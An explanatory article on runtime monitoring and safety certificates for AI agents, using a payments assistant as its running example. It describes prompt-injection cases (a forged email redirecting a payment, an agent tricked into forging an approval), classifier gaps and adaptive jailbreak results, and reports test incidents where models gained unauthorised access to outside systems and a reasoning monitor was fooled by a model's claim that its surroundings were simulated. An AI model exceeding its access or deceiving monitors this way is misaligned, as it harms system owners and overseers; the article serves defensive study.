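# Runtime monitoring and certified state transitions in AI systems

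## States, traces and runtime monitors

Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that checks a system's actual behaviour against a written rule, either while the system runs or afterwards from a record. An engineer writes the rule, and a program called a runtime monitor checks each step the system takes against it. The method works on almost any system that produces observable events, such as a Java program or a sensor network. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools, such as those that send email or move money. Some monitors also issue a certificate, which is evidence that a separate, simpler program can use to check the monitor's answer.

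### The vocabulary, on one example

Suppose a payments assistant, an AI agent, pays bills from a small firm's bank account. It may transfer at most 100 euros a day, and a person must approve each transfer separately beforehand.

The *state* is the set of facts about the system and its surroundings that the monitor keeps track of at one moment. Three facts are enough here: how many euros have gone out today ($m$), whether there is an approval that no transfer has used up ($a$, which is 1 or 0), and whether any transfer has ever gone out without an approval ($u$, also 1 or 0). The state leaves out the payee's name, the emails the assistant has read and what happens inside the language model. Such omissions are normal. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) replaces an agent's whole transcript, which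 grows without limit, with a short list of yes/no facts, such as whether an irreversible call has executed. A state can also leave out facts the monitor needs. If the firm's rule were about payees, the three facts above would be useless.

A *transition* is one step from a state to the next, usually caused by an action. An approval sets $a$ to 1. A transfer of $x$ euros takes the state $(m, a, u)$ to $(m + x,\ 0,\ \max(u, 1 - a))$, so it adds to the total, uses up the approval, and sets the flag $u$ to 1 if there was no approval. Midnight also causes a transition, which resets $m$ to 0. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) gives the general form for tool calls as $s_{k+1} = \Delta(s_k, t_k)$, where the current state $s_k$ and the call $t_k$ together determine the next state.

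A *trace* is the recorded sequence of states or events in one run. It is always finite, even if the system could run forever. The *safe region* is the set of states that someone has declared acceptable, here every state with $m \le 100$ and $u = 0$. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar safe region for agents that need human approvals, consisting of the states in which no unauthorised action has executed.

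Suppose the assistant makes transfers of 40, 35 and 30 euros on one day and gets an approval before each. The flag $u$ stays at 0.

| Step | Event | Sent today (euros) | Unused approval | In the safe region | Verdict on the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start of day | 0 | no | yes | not yet decided |
| 1 | approval | 0 | yes | yes | not yet decided |
| 2 | transfer of 40 | 40 | no | yes | not yet decided |
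| 3 | approval | 40 | yes | yes | not yet decided |
| 4 | transfer of 35 | 75 | no | yes | not yet decided |
| 5 | approval | 75 | yes | yes | not yet decided |
| 6 | transfer of 30 | 105 | no | no | violated |

The total exceeds the cap at step 6, when it rises from 75 to 105 euros. Each transfer was well under 100 euros and had its approval, so a filter that checked transfers one at a time would have passed all three. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that harmful sequences of tool calls can rarely be detected from any single call.

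The last column shows the monitor's verdicts. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". The *verdict* can be satisfied, violated or not yet decided, and it stays undecided through step 5 because a later transfer could still break the cap. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues) notes that a monitor normally cannot change a definite verdict. When the total drops to 0 at midnight, the assistant is back inside the safe region, but the verdict remains "violated" because it covers the whole trace so far, while the safe region classifies individual moments.

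Bartocci and colleagues use the term *instrumentation* for the part that turns a system's raw activity into the events in the table. *A Monitoring and Checking Framework for Run-time Correctness Assurance*, by Lee, Ben-Abdallah and colleagues, gives an early example. The safety rule for a railway crossing refers to a train being in the crossing, but the control program stores only the train's position as a number, so an engineer has to define "in the crossing" as a position below 800. For the payments assistant, the approval is the event that needs care. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, points out that a model's statement that an action is approved is no evidence of approval. The event should come from the approver's own sign-off, through a channel that the assistant cannot write to.

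A monitor cannot check whether an action was approved if the trace doesn't record approvals. Kekatos and colleagues fed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, to an existing monitor, along with a set of rules, one of which required an earlier approval for any financial action. On the banking tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, the monitor flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs. The rule's logic was sound, but the recordings contain no approval events, so every transfer violated it.

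A monitor can have bugs, but anyone who relies on its verdict normally has to trust it. A *certificate* is evidence for a claim that can be checked without trusting whoever produced the evidence. The *checker* is the small, separate, trusted program that accepts or rejects the certificate. For steps 0 to 4 of the example, the certificate could list the events, match each transfer to its approval, and include the running totals. The checker would add 40 and 35, compare 75 with 100, and confirm that each approval comes before its transfer and is used only once.

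With rules this simple the checker does about as much work as the monitor did, so the certificate buys little. It pays off when reaching the verdict takes heavy computation and confirming it does not. That asymmetry was one of the founding ideas of the field: Kannan, Kim and colleagues, in *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework*, recall starting from the observation that checking a result is often cheaper than producing it. (Their framework has a component called the "run-time checker", but that component gives the verdicts. In the vocabulary used here it is part of the monitor.)

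The certificate just described is *retrospective*, meaning it supports the claim that a run satisfied a rule up to a stated moment. A *prospective guarantee* is a claim, under stated assumptions, about steps that have not happened yet. Authors use the word "certificate" for both. Baheri and Wei, for example, use it for a prospective guarantee: an upper bound on the probability that an agent will reach an unsafe state during a task of limited length.

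### Between testing and model checking

Before runtime verification, engineers had two standard ways to gain confidence in software, apart from proving theorems about it by hand. In testing, they run the system on inputs chosen in advance and check the results. In model checking, they build a mathematical model of the system and use a program to examine every run the model allows.

Leucker and Schallhart explain how monitoring differs from model checking using $[\![\varphi]\!]$, the set of all traces that obey a rule $\varphi$. A model checker has to establish that every trace of the model lies in $[\![\varphi]\!]$, while a monitor only has to establish whether $w \in [\![\varphi]\!]$ for a single trace $w$. The monitor's problem is much easier. When nondeterministic finite automata (simple state machines that may have several possible next moves) describe the sets, checking all traces is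 complete for the complexity class PSPACE, while checking one trace is complete for NLOGSPACE, a provably smaller class.

Model checking is hard to apply to the payments assistant because nobody has a usable model of which transfers a language model will propose after reading tomorrow's email. The rules are easy to model. The total, counted in cents, can take 10,001 values up to the cap, and the approval can take two, so the safe region has only 20,002 states. If the model checker assumed that any transfer may happen at any time, it would only report that the cap can be exceeded, which is already known.

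Even where a model exists, a proof about it may not hold for the implementation. Lee and colleagues stress that an implementation is far more detailed than its design, and that the added detail can introduce errors. Testing checks the implementation itself, but only on the inputs tried. They write that monitoring ensures "only that the current execution of the system is correct".

A monitor checks only the run that happened, so if the trace is faithful and the monitor is correct, the verdict is exact, with no sampling error and no gap between model and reality. But the verdict doesn't cover any other run. Leucker and Schallhart remark that a monitor left in place after release amounts to "testing forever", which makes the method complete in a certain sense. Because each verdict arrives with the run and not before it, this seems right only in the sense that every run is checked. They also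 see monitoring as a complement to proof, since a proof often relies on assumptions about a system's environment, and a monitor can check whether those assumptions hold.

The field took shape around 2000 in two places. At the University of Pennsylvania, Kim, Lee and colleagues developed the Monitoring and Checking framework (MaC) in a project funded from 1997 to 2002. They published the first papers on it in 1998 and 1999. One of these, *Formally Specified Monitoring of Temporal Properties* by Kim, Viswanathan and Ben-Abdallah, presents MaC as a bridge between formal specification, which analyses designs, and testing, which deals with real implementations but lacks formality.

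Havelund and Rosu (2001), at NASA's Ames Research Center, had similar aims in *Monitoring Java Programs with Java PathExplorer*. Their reason was pressing, because they expected future spacecraft to make decisions without communication from the ground. NASA's model checkers could handle programs with a few million states but failed on large ones. Havelund and Rosu described runtime verification roughly as a combination of testing and formal methods, and credited MaC as an earlier tool close in spirit to theirs. Their tool checked traces against rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens before, after or until something else. It also searched traces for warning signs of common programming errors. In a trial on 90,000 lines of control software for a rover, that search found a potential deadlock (parts of a program waiting for each other forever) that testing had missed.

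The name "runtime verification" comes from a workshop that Havelund and Rosu started in 2001, where the Pennsylvania group presented its tool for Java. The workshop became a yearly conference in 2010. Monitoring is older than the name, and Bartocci and colleagues acknowledge that other communities had long done it under other names.

### Watching and intervening

An *offline* monitor reads the trace after the run is over. This takes few resources and does not slow the system down, and the monitor can go back and forth through the complete record. Kekatos and colleagues worked this way, replaying old runs without starting an agent. The drawback is that the monitor reports problems late. If the firm checks the assistant's log every night, it learns about the 105 euros only after all three payments have gone out.

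An *online* monitor reads events as they occur, but it may still detect a violation too late to prevent it. Java-MaC, the Pennsylvania group's tool for Java, sent each observation to a separate monitor and let the program keep running, to disturb the program's timing as little as possible. A payments monitor built this way would raise the alarm moments after the third transfer, which is sooner than the next morning but too late to stop the transfer. To prevent it, the system has to wait for the monitor's verdict before acting.

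Leucker and Schallhart define runtime verification in the strict sense as detection only, so any reaction is an addition. Ferrando applies this distinction to events. An *observation event* reports something that is happening, while a *decision event* pauses an operation before it starts, until the monitor returns a decision. A *gate* is a monitor that works on decision events, so it decides on a proposed action before the action executes. When a gate guards a learned controller such as a language model, the literature often calls it a shield.

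*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* describes the gate's cycle for tool calls, which the third transfer illustrates. The state is $(75, 1, 0)$ and the assistant proposes to send 30 euros. The gate suspends the call and computes the resulting state, $(105, 0, 0)$. That state lies outside the safe region, so the gate blocks the call, discards the computed state and sends the assistant an explanation. The real state is still $(75, 1, 0)$. The assistant can now propose a transfer of 25 euros, which would bring the total to exactly 100, and the gate will allow it.

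The blocked transfer was still an attempt, and Ferrando insists on keeping attempts separate from completed effects. The attempt belongs in the audit record, but a gate that treated it as a permanent violation would refuse every later request, including harmless ones. The firm may want to refuse everything after one bad request, but it should choose that policy deliberately rather than end up with it because of how the gate records attempts.

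### Why the method appeals for AI

Baheri and Wei describe an AI agent in terms of control engineering, with the language model as the controller and the software around it as the plant. The controller is opaque and gets replaced every few months, so any safety argument that depends on which model is used quickly goes out of date. Some of the agent's actions, like wiring a payment, cannot be undone. Agents do provide data, since they log the state, the action and the outcome.

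A runtime monitor needs just that. The two payment rules do not mention the model, so the firm could switch to another one without changing the monitor. Kekatos and colleagues' monitors also read only messages, tool calls and tool results, not the model's internal reasoning. Baheri and Wei conclude that their method's certificate belongs to the interface between agent and environment, so it still holds if the model changes.

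The same feature limits what a monitor can catch. An assistant that persuades its approver to pay a fraudulent bill of 40 euros has followed both rules. Kekatos and colleagues say their method cannot judge the meaning of free text, so it would not catch such persuasion.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behaviour of language-model agents. It finds that runtime monitoring is the most mature way of enforcing safety, but that the guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. People who deploy an agent usually care about much longer stretches, mostly in the future.

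If a checker accepts a certificate that the payments assistant followed both rules in its last thousand transfers, what has the firm learned about those transfers, and does it have any reason to trust the next one?

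## How the safe region is defined for an AI system

A certificate covers only what the state contains. For those thousand transfers, an accepted certificate establishes that the daily totals and approvals followed the rules, but the firm learns nothing from it about who received the money, because the engineer left the recipient out of the state.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains that every machine-checked proof shows only that a theorem follows from particular definitions and assumptions. A proof checker cannot establish whether the formal model matches the real system or whether the specification matches what people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which language models wrote formal descriptions of real distributed systems. The descriptions scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on conformance to the code. One description of ZooKeeper, a service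 that coordinates groups of servers, kept stale votes that the real code overwrites, so a valid proof about it might not apply to ZooKeeper itself.

### The abstraction map

An *abstraction map* is a function that turns a full history, such as an agent's transcript or a car's sensor log, into the few facts the monitor tracks. Baheri and Wei write it as $\varphi: \mathcal{H} \to \mathcal{S}$, where $\mathcal{H}$ contains every possible transcript and $\mathcal{S}$ is a finite set of states. For the payments assistant, $\varphi(h) = (m, a, u)$.

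After the approver signs off a 40-euro bill from the electricity company, the assistant might pay the company, or it might send the 40 euros to a stranger if it has read an email with forged bank details. Both histories map to the state $(40, 0, 0)$, which lies in the safe region. The certified claim is therefore true of both, and a checker would correctly accept a certificate for either run.

A stricter rule would not help, because both Mondays map to the state $(40, 0, 0)$, so any safe region accepts both or rejects both. A safe region can separate harmful histories from harmless ones only if $\varphi$ never maps a harmful history and a harmless one to the same state.

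The repair is to track the recipient's bank account. Each approval now includes an account number, and a new flag turns to 1 if a transfer ever goes to a different account from the approved one. Tracking the supplier's name would not be enough, because the forged email keeps the electricity company's name and changes only the account number. With 200 approved accounts, the safe region grows from 20,002 states to 2,010,201, which is still easy for a program to handle.

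Baheri and Wei state that anything that affects what happens next must appear in either the description of the action or the state. For a "delete" command, that includes the file's path. When they removed one fact (whether the agent had obtained confirmation) from a working state description, a statistical test on the logs detected the omission. Such a test can show that a list of facts is incomplete, but it cannot prove that one is complete.

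*Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) measures how a coarser description affects judges that are language models. Seven models judged 2,203 recorded cases from four benchmarks of agent behaviour, once from the full record and again with some detail hidden. Among judgments that were correct on the full record, 31.0% failed when several steps appeared as one combined action, 30.9% when a sub-agent had done part of the work out of view, and 20.3% when a short marker replaced the older history. Restoring the detail corrected 85.5% of the failures.

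In some of those failures the judge gave a wrong verdict, and in others it gave no usable verdict. Judges that answered directly were more often wrong, while judges that first had to list their evidence tended to abstain. Abstaining seems much better than giving a wrong verdict, since a system can treat a missing verdict as an objection. A formal monitor that reads only $\varphi(h)$ normally can't abstain, because it can't detect that the recipient is missing. It returns its usual verdict instead.

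### Physical quantities and tool permissions

For cars and robots, engineers usually define the safe region using measurable quantities such as distance, speed and time. Yang and Wang (2025) did this in *Taming Silent Failures* for a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. When the detector classifies an object within 30 metres ahead as a pedestrian, it must report that object with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames for as long as the object stays in that area.

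Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 hard ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios. In 31 of the hard ones the detector failed without any internal sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these. In the two it missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as some other object, such as a statue. The rule applies only to objects classified as pedestrians, so it did not trigger.

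A monitor checks a rule about pedestrians and metres against a perception system's report of them. The typical error with physical quantities is to mistake that report for the actual scene. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, warn that sensor noise and partial views carry over into any symbolic description of a scene. They recommend that perception components report "unknown" when their operating assumptions fail, so that the monitor doesn't receive a guess as a fact.

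For software agents, the safe region is more often defined by true-or-false facts about tools and permissions. In Baheri and Wei's file-system sandbox, the state records whether the agent is in a protected directory, can write there, has obtained confirmation and has issued a destructive call. They name two harmful sequences. One is changing permissions in the production directory before confirmation and then writing or deleting there. The other is deleting something elsewhere and then using the send tool.

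Such facts are far easier to observe than pedestrians, and the usual error is to leave some unsafe behavior out of the definition. For example, under Baheri and Wei's definition, an agent that reads a confidential file and sends it out without deleting anything never enters the unsafe region.

Missing records can also hide violations of a ban. *VIGIL* (2026), a system for enforcing rules on AI agents' tool calls, converts each call into a typed event and makes the closed-world assumption that anything not in the events did not happen. A ban on network traffic therefore counts as met if no network call appears in the trace. This is reasonable as long as the events are complete. But if the agent starts a program that opens its own connection, and no event records that connection, the ban still counts as met.

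*VIGIL* also treats a condition on a missing argument as false. If the payments log omits the recipient, the rule "no transfer to an unlisted account" passes every transfer, because "the account is unlisted" is always false. The rule "every transfer goes to a listed account" fails every transfer, because "the account is listed" is always false too. The two rules are equivalent when the log is complete, but the second at least makes a gap in the log obvious, much as the missing approval events did in Kekatos and colleagues' banking runs. This is a good reason to write rules as requirements where possible.

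### Text classifiers and internal activations

A rule such as "no offensive language" does not refer to a directly measurable quantity, so engineers train a classifier and use its score to define the safe region. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) uses a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. The paper defines $\ell = 0.5 - c$, where $c$ is the classifier's probability that a text is offensive, and counts the text as unsafe when $\ell \le 0$.

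The typical error here is a score that doesn't reflect what the text means. For example, politely worded misinformation can score as perfectly safe. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that misinformation and encouragement of self-harm need a richer notion of harm than their classifier provides. They also grade their results with the same classifier, so their experiments could not have exposed this kind of error.

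Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for gaps in three toxicity classifiers, built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 harmful texts through each classifier and recorded the *hidden state* just before the final score, which is the list of numbers that the network has computed from the text. They drew boxes around these points and asked whether the classifier would flag everything inside. The score rises with a weighted sum of the hidden state, so it is enough to check the lowest-scoring corner of a box,

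$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\ w_i u_i) + b,$$

where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the box's limits in dimension $i$, and $w_i$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and offset. Every box contained points that the classifier would let through, even though all three classifiers had looked good on ordinary tests.

These holes may not correspond to any prompt that someone could write, because Kezins and colleagues cannot turn a point in the box back into text. The boxes also fit the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, poorly. A single box built from 9,900 of the examples captured only 23% of 100 harmful examples held back for testing. Even if the classifier had passed the check on that box, the certificate would have missed most of the harmful inputs it was meant to cover.

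Other researchers draw the safe region itself in the hidden states of the model that writes the text, so that a monitor can act before the words appear. Karnik and Bansal use reachability analysis, which works backwards from a set of failures to every state that leads into it. For a hidden state $z_t$ at token $t$ they define

$$V(z_t) = \min_{\tau \in [t, T]} \ell(z_\tau),$$

the worst score between now and the end of the response. If $V(z_t) \le 0$, the text will become unsafe unless something intervenes. They train a network to estimate $V$. On Llama2-7b, the more cautious of their two versions caught 98% of unsafe completions and passed 75% of safe ones. That model's responses were unsafe for only 4% to 14% of the prompts in their three datasets, and at those rates most alarms would be false.

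*Control barrier functions*, which also come from control engineering, are an alternative. A function $b$ is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary, and the controller must keep

$$\dot b(h) \ge -\alpha\, b(h),$$

where $h$ is now the hidden state, $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the state gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, learn $b$ from hidden states labelled safe or unsafe. While the model writes, they check $b$ at each token and, if the condition fails, make the smallest change to the hidden state that restores it.

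They trained their barriers on 320 harmful behaviours from the HarmBench benchmark and tested them on 80 others, using nine standard attack methods and four open models. They also tested against an adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model and was not used in training. The table gives rates without and with steering, in per cent.

| Model | Standard attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused |
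|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 | 28.0 → 32.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 |

The defence gives excellent results against standard attacks with little increase in refusals of harmless prompts, although Qwen2-1.5B's score on a school mathematics test fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Its results against the adaptive attack range from very good to weak, and the Gemma figure varied widely over five training runs. Stronger steering helps, but Qwen2-1.5B refused 77% of harmless prompts at the strongest setting.

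Tran and colleagues prove that their correction satisfies the barrier condition under a local approximation of how the hidden state moves. They note that the guarantee covers hidden states rather than text, and holds only if the learned barrier captures the intended property. The barrier may not always do so, because every token of a harmful response inherits the label "unsafe", even a harmless opening such as a greeting, which blurs the boundary that the barrier is supposed to learn. No person wrote the region, so nobody can read it to see which texts it allows, a typical weakness of regions defined in activations.

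In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger property, that the state stays at least a fixed distance from the boundary. They say the guarantee applies to their mathematical model and the toxicity score, not to a deployed language model. The proof assumes continuous corrections, but their program makes corrections in small steps. In 150 simulated runs of a tiny two-token model, none crossed the boundary, but 1.3% came closer to it than the proven margin. Singh and colleagues think the steps are a plausible cause but have not yet confirmed this.

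### Why a valid certificate can miss a harm

If a checker confirms that $\varphi(h)$ lies in the safe region but the run still does harm, the rule was wrong, the state description was too coarse, or an observation was false. Asking what would repair the problem distinguishes these cases.

*The rule is wrong.* Suppose the engineer meant to write "$m \le 100$ and $u = 0$" but typed "or" instead of "and". The assistant sends 90 euros without approval, which leads to the state $(90, 0, 1)$. The total is under 100, so the state satisfies the rule as written and the checker accepts the certificate. The state contained all the necessary information, so changing "or" to "and" fixes the problem.

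Tolmach and Klaus give a less visible example, from a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues. A language model had to formalise the false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the correct value is 45). The model declared $x$ to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable.

*The state description is too coarse.* This is the problem in the Monday example with the forged bank details. The bank's log contains the right account number and the rule is sound for the facts it mentions, but $\varphi$ discards the account number. The only fix is to add a new fact to the state description.

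*The observation is false.* Suppose the assistant can write to the approval log, and a malicious email tricks it into entering an approval for a 90-euro transfer. The monitor computes $(90, 0, 0)$, which is in the safe region, although no person approved the transfer. The rule is correct and the state includes the right variables, but one of them has the wrong value. A new rule would still depend on the forged log, so the firm has to change the source of the approval event.

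Misdiagnosing a failure can lead to the wrong repair. Yang and Wang describe the pedestrian labelled as a statue as a gap in the specification, and propose a new rule that a true pedestrian must never receive the label "statue". That rule can be evaluated in a simulator, where the true pedestrians are known, but not by a monitor in a car on the road. The failure was a false observation, and the repair is a second source of information. For example, in one of their successful detections, glare hid a pedestrian from the detector for 12 frames, and the monitor flagged the disappearance because it had already been tracking that pedestrian.

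Failures are much harder to diagnose with a learned barrier. If Tran and colleagues' defended model writes something harmful, the boundary may be in the wrong place, or the hidden state at that layer may not separate harmful from harmless continuations at all. We cannot tell which problem caused the failure from attack success rates.

### A test environment that was not isolated

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in its cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. But an outside partner had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

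Suppose someone had certified before these tests that if the environment is isolated, no action in it can affect an outside system. This may well have been true, since Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred under proper isolation. But the environment was not properly isolated, so the certificate would have supported no conclusion about whether actions in it could affect outside systems. It would have remained valid without protecting the owners of those systems.

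The certificate could still have been useful because it would have put the assumption in writing, where someone could check it. Anthropic first found three of the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It later searched about 481 million transcripts, starting with signs of internet access such as public IP addresses and web addresses. A monitor that looked for the same signs during the tests could have voided the certificate at the first outside connection.

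The false observation here came from a sentence in a prompt, which nobody had checked against the network. A model's own account is no more reliable. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. The rules were also incomplete, since none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Even with better observation, a monitor would have had no stated boundary to enforce.

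Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A certificate conditional on isolation would not have misled anyone there, because everyone involved knew the model was not isolated.

### What a narrow region still rules out

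Certificates for AI systems are useful even though someone can always name a harm that the state leaves out, because a narrow, openly stated region still rules out the harms it covers. Tolmach and Klaus point to seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C with a machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires, for every input. The proof does not extend to the applications that run on the kernel, and it took years of expert work on the specification, but engineers who build on seL4 can rely on the part it covers.

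A narrow region can also limit harms that it does not describe. The payments certificate does not include recipients, so it cannot rule out fraud among the firm's thousand transfers. But if the amounts come from the bank's own records, it does establish that no more than 100 euros left the account through the assistant on any day. Fraudulent transfers through the assistant therefore cost the firm at most 100 euros a day, however the recipients deceived the assistant or the approver.

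The reply depends on the definition being openly stated. It would be misleading to label the payments assistant "certified safe". The firm can instead use the claim "at most 100 euros a day, according to the bank's records", which an auditor can dispute.

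## What a monitor can conclude from a finite run

The rule "at most 100 euros a day" doesn't specify a time span. The firm could mean every day so far, or every day the assistant will ever work. The bank's records are enough to check the claim about the days so far. They can't prove the claim about all days, however many there are, because that claim also covers days after the trace ends.

### Safety and liveness

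Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states. (A run that ends repeats its last state forever.) A property is a set of such runs, namely those that obey some rule. A *safety property* requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, $P$ is a safety property if

$$\forall \sigma \notin P:\ \exists i \ge 0:\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\,\beta \notin P,$$

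where $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are infinite runs, $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of $\sigma$, and $\sigma_i\,\beta$ is the run that starts with $\sigma_i$ and continues with $\beta$. So every run that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, and such a beginning is a *bad prefix*. The daily cap is a safety property. On the day with transfers of 40, 35 and 30 euros, steps 0 to 6 form a bad prefix, since nothing that happens later can bring that day's total back under 100.

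A *liveness property* requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. Here the definition is that every finite trace $\alpha$ has some continuation that obeys the rule:

$$\forall \alpha:\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P.$$

"The bank eventually confirms a transfer" is a liveness property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, because the confirmation could still arrive after a month of silence.

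Many rules combine a safety property with a liveness property, such as "no transfer goes out before the first approval, and the first approval does come". Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part contains every run whose finite prefixes can all be extended to runs that obey the rule. The liveness part contains the runs that obey the rule, plus every run with a bad prefix, which is one that can't be extended in this way. Only the runs that obey the rule are therefore in both parts. A finite trace can refute only the safety part.

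### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Monitoring of real-time properties*, made the monitor's three verdicts precise by considering all possible continuations of a trace. For a finite trace $u$ and a rule $\varphi$,

$$[u \models \varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{satisfied} & \text{if } uw \text{ obeys } \varphi \text{ for every infinite } w,\\ \text{violated} & \text{if } uw \text{ obeys } \varphi \text{ for no infinite } w,\\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

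The table applies this to three rules for the payments assistant. In temporal logic, where $G$ means "always" and $F$ means "eventually", they are $G(m \le 100)$, $F\,\text{confirmed}$ and $G(\text{request} \to F\,\text{answer})$.

| Step | Event | Always within the cap | Eventually confirmed | Every request eventually answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start of day | undecided | undecided | undecided |
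| 1 | assistant requests approval | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | approver says yes | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 3 | transfer of 40 | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 4 | bank confirms the transfer | undecided | satisfied | undecided |
| 5 | assistant requests approval | undecided | satisfied | undecided |
| 6 | approver says yes | undecided | satisfied | undecided |
| 7 | transfer of 65 | violated | satisfied | undecided |

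The confirmation at step 4 completes a *good prefix*, a finite trace whose every continuation obeys the rule. A rule is a *co-safety property* if every run that obeys it has a good prefix. If the bank had never confirmed anything, the verdict would have stayed undecided.

The last column never changes. At step 2 the approver has answered every request but could ignore the next one. At step 5 a request is open, but the approver could still answer it. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) prove the general case in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*. Any finite trace could be followed by requests forever with no answer, which would break the rule, or by answers forever, which would satisfy it. So no finite trace is a good or a bad prefix.

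Some rules can be shown to be satisfied by one finite run and violated by another. *Computer Says No* (Francalanza and Cini, 2020), whose monitors back each verdict with a proof, gives the example of a traffic light that must stay green until it turns orange. Green, green, orange satisfies the rule, and green, green, red violates it. A light that stays green forever also violates it, but no finite run of green establishes that.

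There are infinitely many continuations, so a monitor can't try them all. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, describes how to avoid this:

1. Translate the rule and its negation into two finite-state machines that accept infinite runs.
2. In each machine, mark the states from which at least one accepted run is still possible.
3. Feed the trace to both machines. If the rule's machine can no longer be in a marked state, no continuation obeys the rule and the verdict is "violated". If this happens in the negation's machine, the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise it is "undecided".

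For the traffic light, the combined and minimised monitor has three states, one per verdict. In the worst case, a monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but for 54 specifications from real projects, the number of states was in the same range as the formula's length.

Bauer and colleagues also noticed that, with three verdicts, the verdict on a compound rule doesn't follow from the verdicts on its parts. Before anything has happened, "the first event is an approval" and "the first event is something else" are both undecided, yet one of them must be true, so "one or the other" is already satisfied. For most pairs of undecided rules, "one or the other" is undecided too. Amjad and colleagues solve this by giving each rule two sets, the traces that establish it and the traces that refute it. The sets for a compound rule do follow from the sets for its parts, provided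 that the union of two sets also includes any trace whose every continuation ends up in one set or the other. They proved, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to check each step, that this version of the logic has the same content as ordinary temporal logic on infinite runs. An engineer can therefore use one formula for both model checking and monitoring without changing its meaning.

### "Always safe" and "safe up to step n"

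Suppose a trace has stayed in the safe region $R$ for $n$ steps. The rule "always safe" is still undecided if even one possible continuation leaves $R$, and the trace alone normally can't rule that out. A finite run can therefore refute the rule but can't confirm it, however long it is.

"Safe up to step $n$" is a different statement:

$$s_0 \in R,\quad s_1 \in R,\quad \ldots,\quad s_n \in R.$$

A retrospective certificate certifies only that the run was safe through step $n$, which doesn't depend on $s_{n+1}$. Every continuation of the trace has the same states up to $s_n$, so the verdict is definite by step $n$. The firm can issue a new certificate after each transfer, each covering one more step than the last, but none will certify that the run will always be safe.

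People often leave out the words "up to step $n$", and software can leave them out too. Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two truth values is misleading, because it must report a rule as true or false even when the trace so far doesn't determine which. A dashboard with a green light for "compliant" has this problem. The light would have been green when the assistant had sent 75 euros, one transfer before it exceeded the cap.

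A long series of "undecided" verdicts doesn't confirm that a system obeys its rule. For safety properties, a run on which the verdict stays undecided forever does obey the rule, but nobody can observe a run forever. For other rules, even an endless "undecided" wouldn't be enough. Suppose a payments assistant must either stay in normal mode forever, or stay in normal or maintenance mode until a supervisor signs off, which must eventually happen. (This rule is adapted from a formula by Bauer and colleagues.) An assistant that stays in normal mode forever obeys the rule, and one that stays in maintenance mode forever without a sign-off breaks it, but the monitor returns "undecided" at every step of both runs.

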